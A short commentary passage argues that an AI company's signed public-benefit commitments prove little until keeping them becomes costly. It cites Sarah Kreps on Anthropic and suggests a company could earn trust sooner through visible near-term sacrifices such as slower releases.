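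Signing even a well-drafted commitment would not prove that the company will keep it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made the same point about Anthropic's duty to the public in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). She expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". A company that wants trust sooner could begin with limits that require a sacrifice now, such as a slower release schedule, and let people see whether it keeps them.
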